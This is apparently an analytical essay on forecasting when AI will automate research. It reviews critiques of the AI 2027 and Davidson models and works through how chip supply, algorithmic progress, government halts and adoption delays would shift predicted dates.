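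Test scores can also differ from performance in everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasts of task length with OpenAI's and Google's published figures on their own staff's AI use. At 80% reliability, the task lengths extrapolated from METR's measure were 33 times as long as those AI could complete inside OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those inside Google. AI 2027's forecasts were more than 110 times too high for both companies.

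The AI 2027 forecast can be nearly right for METR's tests and far too high for real research. A 33-fold gap between the two measures is about five doublings, or 20 months if each doubling takes four months. If both measures grew at the same rate, a forecaster who relied on the tests would predict the automation of real work about 20 months too early. Naam finds the gap is growing, which would make the error larger.

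### Two sceptical reviews

In 2023 Trent Kannegieter reviewed Davidson's model and gave five reasons to expect later dates. The argument about reasoning has held up worst. Kannegieter argued that models built like those of 2020 could never do safety-critical jobs reliably, because they couldn't apply abstract ideas to new situations. The evidence was a set of visual puzzles on which the best program scored 31% and people averaged 84%. Thirteen months later, OpenAI's o3 model scored about 76% on a similar set. Kannegieter allowed that a breakthrough might solve the problem, and reasoning models may have been that breakthrough. Nobody has tested whether 2020 algorithms would have achieved the same with enough compute.

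Kannegieter also expected training data to get worse as AI-written text filled the internet and as lawsuits and unions restricted the use of human work. Developers have since trained models more on problems with checkable answers, and progress has sped up. Human text could still run short, but any delay from worse data has been too small to see.

Kannegieter was right that automation would raise GDP less than Davidson assumed, but wrong that this would leave less money for AI research. GDP has hardly responded to automation. Funding for AI research came from technology companies' profits and from investors, and it grew much faster than in Davidson's model.

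Another argument was that many researchers working at once would duplicate more of each other's work than Davidson assumed. An extreme version, in which doubling research effort speeds up progress by only 7%, moved the forecast for full automation from 2040 to 2045. Critics replied at the time that using AI to make existing researchers faster doesn't add people working in parallel. AI has mostly helped in this way so far, so the argument remains largely untested.

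The last forecast was that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan could delay AI progress by 20 months. Scholars surveyed in April 2023 put the chance of an attack within a year at almost 24% on average. No attack came, but that is only weak evidence that their estimate was too high. The models still leave out the risk of an invasion.

The writer titotal, a computational physicist, attacked the equations behind AI 2027's timeline in 2025. In one version of that model, AI could complete 15-minute tasks at the start, the first doubling took 4.5 months, and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for n doublings was therefore

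4.5 × (1 − 0.9<sup>n</sup>) ÷ 0.1 months

This never exceeds 45 months, however large n is, so in less than four years AI would be able to complete infinitely long tasks. Reaching ten-year tasks takes 37 months. If AI could complete only 15-nanosecond tasks at the start, reaching ten-year tasks would still take just 45 months. With a constant doubling time, starting from such short tasks would add 13 years. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the chosen curve and little on what AI can do today.

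That objection held up. Lifland accepted some of titotal's criticisms and later allowed for uncertainty about the 10%, which the first version had treated as fixed. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* describes a second method, which estimated when AI would master a set of research tasks and then added time for the skills those tasks didn't cover. titotal criticised that method too. By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues listed disagreement about the curve as one of the "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from task length.

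titotal had also wondered whether the faster progress of 2024 and early 2025 was only a temporary bump. It wasn't, as the models of early 2026 continued the faster trend. titotal was right that the project had little evidence for its curve, but the dates it produced may still turn out to be closer than those of many forecasters with more cautious methods.

### What a few years of data can show

The two main curves in AI 2027's model are hard to tell apart at first. If the doubling time stays at 4.5 months, then after a year AI can complete tasks about six times as long. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the tasks are about eight times as long. A constant doubling time of 4.1 months would also give eight, so a year of data isn't enough to distinguish a steady trend from one that is heading for infinity. After three years, the two original curves differ by a factor of about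 150.

Epoch AI tested different curves on the three capability measures where progress had sped up, and two separate straight lines predicted unseen results best. This is evidence against continuous acceleration so far, but it doesn't show why the trend changed or whether it will change again.

Data on the causes of progress are also weak because the main inputs have grown together. Suppose research labour and experiment compute both double every year. A model that gives labour an exponent of 0.55 and compute 0.45 fits the progress perfectly, and so does one that gives labour 0.3 and compute 0.7, because in both the pace of research doubles each year. If the supply of chips then stopped growing while AI kept doubling research labour, the first model would predict a 46% increase in the pace of research over the next year, and the second only 23%. No leading company has gone a year without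 adding chips, so forecasters can't tell which model is right.

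## Adding the missing factors to a simple model

Even when past data can't show which model is right, a forecaster can work out how much each omission would matter. This can be done by hand for a simple base example in which AI needs four more orders of magnitude of effective compute to go from partial to full automation. Compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold, so the gap closes in 3.7 years. These numbers, and the changes to them below, are illustrative, although some are close to recent measurements.

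### Slower chips and faster algorithms

Fourfold annual growth in compute spending is realistic for a leading developer today. Anthropic spent an estimated $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI's spending is growing threefold a year.

No company can keep that up indefinitely, because the computing power of the chips sold worldwide grows only about 2.5-fold a year. A company whose computing power grows fourfold a year increases its share of the total 1.6-fold a year. If it started with a tenth of the world's AI chips, it would own all of them in less than five years. If the developer's growth fell immediately to 2.5-fold a year, the gap in the base example would take 4.6 years to close.

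The right growth rate also depends on what the chips are for. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while ordinary computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A forecaster estimating how many AI workers a company can run should use something like the higher figure, but the lower one is safer for training runs.

The estimate of 4.6 years assumes that algorithms keep improving threefold a year. If progress in algorithms depends entirely on experiment compute, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, it slows in proportion to the growth of compute, and half of that slowdown happens within months. Algorithms then improve about 2.1-fold a year, and closing the gap takes 5.6 years.

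If compute again grows fourfold a year and AI doubles the rate of algorithmic progress, from threefold to ninefold a year, the gap closes in 2.6 years. This assumption is fairly cautious, because it makes effective compute grow 1.44 times as fast as before. That is close to the 1.4-fold speed-up METR found when it included models from all developers, and well below its main estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic.

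Modelers can easily count AI's help twice, because today's rate of progress already includes some of it. If AI has already made algorithmic progress 1.2 times as fast, doubling the rate people would achieve alone closes the gap in 2.9 years, while doubling today's rate closes it in 2.6. The AI Futures Project corrected a related error in August 2026. Its code had treated today's pace as the pace without AI, which made some predicted dates too early.

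### Errors that cancel

If compute grows 2.5-fold and algorithms improve ninefold, the gap closes in 3.0 years. A forecaster who missed both changes would have predicted 3.7 years, only nine months too late despite large errors in both growth rates.

If AI made algorithmic progress 43% faster instead of doubling it, the errors would cancel completely and the forecast date would be exactly right.

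The mistakes would matter to anyone who used the model to choose a policy. If a government froze the growth of compute at the start and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, the forecaster's model implies that full automation would be delayed by 4.7 years. With the true growth rates, in which algorithms account for more of the progress, the delay would be only 1.2 years.

A correct date is therefore weak evidence for the model behind it. Checking chip supply and algorithmic efficiency separately, as far as outsiders can measure them, is more informative. Lifland and Kokotajlo faced the same two opposing effects. They adjusted their dates for slower growth in compute and staff, and noted that the adjustment did not yet account for AI's help with research.

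### What a median leaves out

The next factor is a 30% chance that governments halt development for two years at some point before AI reaches the threshold. Full automation then has a 70% chance of taking 3.7 years and a 30% chance of taking 5.7. The median is still 3.7 years, but the mean rises to 4.3. A forecaster who published only the median would give the same date whether the chance of a halt was zero or 49%.

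In a real forecast the median would move somewhat, because the date without a halt is uncertain too. If that date is equally likely to fall anywhere between 1.7 and 5.7 years away, a 30% chance of a two-year halt raises both the median and the mean to 4.3 years. But the median still says little about how long a halt might last:

| 30% chance of a halt lasting | Median | Mean |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2 years | 4.3 years | 4.3 years |
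| 10 years | 4.6 years | 6.7 years |

The mean isn't a complete answer either, since it can be later than the median for purely technical reasons. According to a discussion on the AI Futures Project's blog, late dates tend to be more spread out because compute and staff will probably grow more slowly in later years. If the gap is equally likely to be two, four or six orders of magnitude, and the growth rate halves after four years, the gap closes in 1.9, 3.7 or 7.1 years. The mean is then 4.2 years and the median 3.7, without any change in policy.

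A reader can learn more from separate figures for the date if nobody intervenes, the chance of a halt, and its likely length. Published forecasts haven't always made clear whether their dates assume no intervention. The AI Futures Project admitted in August that its supplementary materials implied an adjustment for political slowdowns, while some of its forecasters were assuming there would be none. All of its forecasters now assume no political slowdowns.

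Probabilities for several dates also show changes that a median can hide. The project's Brendan Halstead thought its model was too confident in giving a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead cut these to 60% and 80%, which roughly doubled the chance that it arrives after January 2035.

### The last order of magnitude

If AI's abilities rise evenly across the gap, from 20% of tasks to 100%, the last order of magnitude takes AI from 80% to 100%. In the base example, this last stretch takes about 11 months. When AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress, the same stretch takes less than eight months.

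This interval can matter more for risk than the arrival date, because during it developers have AI nearly as capable as the system they are worried about. A safety team that needs three months to test a model and fix the problems it finds could do so three times in 11 months, but only twice in eight.

Two forecasts can also agree on the date but disagree about this interval. In the last row of the table, AI doesn't speed up algorithmic progress during the first two orders of magnitude. With AI's help, progress is then 1.5 times as fast during the third and three times as fast during the fourth.

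| Growth in compute and algorithms | Years to close the gap | Months for the last order of magnitude |
|---|---:|---:|
| Base example | 3.7 | 11.1 |
| Compute grows 2.5-fold | 4.6 | 13.7 |
| Algorithms improve ninefold | 2.6 | 7.7 |
| Both changes | 3.0 | 8.9 |
| Compute grows 2.5-fold and AI's help increases | 3.7 | 6.6 |

The arrival date in the last row is only nine days later than in the base example, but developers have nearly capable AI for four and a half months less. The difference would be larger if AI's help grew faster. Cotra calculates that if the recent acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

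The timing of a pause matters for the same reason. A six-month pause delays full automation by six months no matter when it happens, but it gives people more time with nearly capable AI (17 months instead of 11) only if it happens during the last order of magnitude.

Halstead manually set minimum and maximum lengths for takeoff in the AI Futures Project's forecast. In a quarter of the simulations, takeoff had to last at least six months, to allow for research steps that can't be sped up. Halstead also chose the maximum at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit, because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips.

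### Adding a delay in adoption

If businesses take five years to put fully capable AI to use, the capability in the base example still arrives after 3.7 years, but the full economic effect arrives after 8.7. Doubling the delay would move the economic date to 13.7 years. It would not change the capability date unless poor sales also reduced spending on chips.

The delay also makes economic forecasts less sensitive to changes in AI research. If algorithms improve ninefold a year, the capability arrives 31% sooner, but its economic effect arrives only 13% sooner.

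### When one factor changes another

So far, the chance of a halt has not depended on how fast AI improves. To link the two, suppose technical progress is equally likely to be fast, closing the gap in 2.6 years, or slow, closing it in 4.6 years, and that a halt adds two years. The overall chance of a halt is 30% in every row below, but the rows differ in how that chance depends on the speed of progress.

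| Chance of a halt | 2.6 years | 4.6 years | 6.6 years | Standard deviation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 30% at either speed | 35% | 50% | 15% | 1.4 years |
| 50% if fast, 10% if slow | 25% | 70% | 5% | 1.0 years |
| 10% if fast, 50% if slow | 45% | 30% | 25% | 1.6 years |

The standard deviation measures how widely the arrival dates are spread around their average. If fast progress alarms governments into stopping, the spread narrows, because halts delay the earliest arrivals. The spread widens if fast progress makes governments race, because halts then mostly delay AI that was already going to arrive late.

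All three rows have the same median, 4.6 years, and the same mean, 4.2 years, but the chance that AI arrives within 2.6 years ranges from 25% to 45%. A government preparing for an early arrival would need to know which row was closest to the truth, and it couldn't tell from the median or the mean.

### Scenarios, yearly probabilities and feedback equations

The easiest way to include politics is to describe a few separate scenarios and work out the date in each. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote AI 2027 one period at a time until they reached an ending, then added a more hopeful branch from roughly the same premises. CFG, a European think tank, cites the shared scenarios used in climate research as a precedent, because they combine a story about society with modelled economic figures.

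Scenarios need evidence that each future is possible and consistent, such as how long a law takes to pass and how many chips it would cover. They neither require nor provide probabilities. Extra detail can make a scenario more convincing while making it less likely. If a story has ten independent steps, each with an 80% chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%.

A forecaster who needs an overall probability can instead assign an event a yearly probability. A 9.2% yearly chance of a halt adds up to 30% over 3.7 years. Estimating such a rate requires a record of similar events, and the record for AI is very short. No industry-wide halt has happened in the four years since ChatGPT's release, but even if the yearly chance were 40%, four years without one would have a 13% chance of happening.

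A constant yearly chance also implies that a halt is more likely when progress is slower, an assumption the forecaster may not want. At 9.2% a year, the chance of a halt is 22% if the gap closes in 2.6 years and 36% if it takes 4.6, because there is more time for one to happen. If fast progress alarms governments, a halt should instead be more likely when progress is faster, and the yearly chance would have to depend on what AI can do.

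Full feedback equations can represent that dependence, but they require data on how strongly each factor responds to the others. In a political feedback, for example, AI incidents might affect public concern, which affects regulation, which in turn affects the growth of compute. If the forecaster knows the strength of each link only to within a factor of two, the estimate of the combined effect could be eight times too large or too small.

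Even the feedback from AI to AI research is hard to measure. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) breaks it into elasticities, which measure how much one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. Combining them shows whether AI progress could keep accelerating without growth in human labour or computing power. Two of the paper's authors, in a note for METR (2026), call their estimates of the elasticities "very loose". They are least certain about how much algorithmic progress speeds up as AI improves, and they list data that companies could release to help with the estimates.

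*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a single number, similar to the reproduction number of an infectious disease. The effects of an improvement grow from one development cycle to the next if the number is above one and fade if it is below one. To estimate it, researchers would need to know how strongly AI helps research, how well improvements carry over to the next model, how long each cycle lasts and how quickly further progress gets harder.

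A few years of data may not be enough to tell whether each cycle of improvement adds less than the one before or more. If the first cycle adds 1% to capability and each later cycle adds 0.9 times as much as the one before, the total is 2.7% after three cycles and 8.8% after 20. If each later cycle adds 1.1 times as much instead, the total is 3.3% after three cycles, which would be hard to tell from 2.7%, but 57% after 20.

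### When more detail stops helping

More equations are worth adding if they could change the forecast by more than its existing uncertainty and the forecaster has some evidence for the new numbers. A three-month permit delay makes little difference to an arrival date that is uncertain by seven years, but it would matter a lot in a forecast of the last order of magnitude, which takes less than a year.

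The inputs to METR's simple model are mostly educated guesses, and testing it on data from before 2026 probably isn't feasible, because AI automated very little research before 2025. A more complex model would be just as hard to test and would need more guesses. METR's Thomas Kwa expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it. The extra parameters in the AI Futures Model don't account for a deliberate slowdown either.

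The second decimal place in the base example's answer, 3.71 years, is also misleading. If the gap is uncertain by just one order of magnitude either way, the answer ranges from 2.8 to 4.6 years.

The table below shows how leaving out each factor biases a forecast. Sizes in years refer to the 3.7-year base example unless the table says otherwise, and the confidence ratings are rough judgements.

| Omission | Direction of the error | Likely size | Confidence |
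|---|---|---|---|
| AI's help with research | Dates too late | About 1 year if AI doubles algorithmic progress, more if its help grows | High on direction, low on size |
| Slower growth in chip supply | Dates too early | 0.9 years, or 1.9 if algorithms slow in proportion | Moderate |
| A complete stop in chip growth | Dates too early | 5 to 13 years, depending on how much research needs extra chips | Low |
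| Limits on training data | Dates too early | Small so far, unknown for work that is hard to check | Low |
| Power shortages and local opposition | Dates too early | Probably months so far | Moderate |
| Voluntary delays by companies | Dates too early | Days to months | Moderate |
| Government halts or limits | Dates too early and too certain | 7 months on average for a 30% chance of a two-year halt | High on direction, low on size |
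| Subsidies and rivalry | Usually too late | Unknown | Low |
| AI's help with making chips | Takeoff too slow | Could make takeoffs of more than five years unlikely | Low |
| Slow adoption | Economic dates too early, capability dates little changed | Years, possibly decades | High on direction, moderate on size |
| Links between progress and policy | Spread too wide or too narrow | Standard deviation of 1.0 to 1.6 years in the example above | Low |
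| Catastrophic harm | No direct effect on dates, but advice based on them is incomplete | Unknown | High that it matters for policy |
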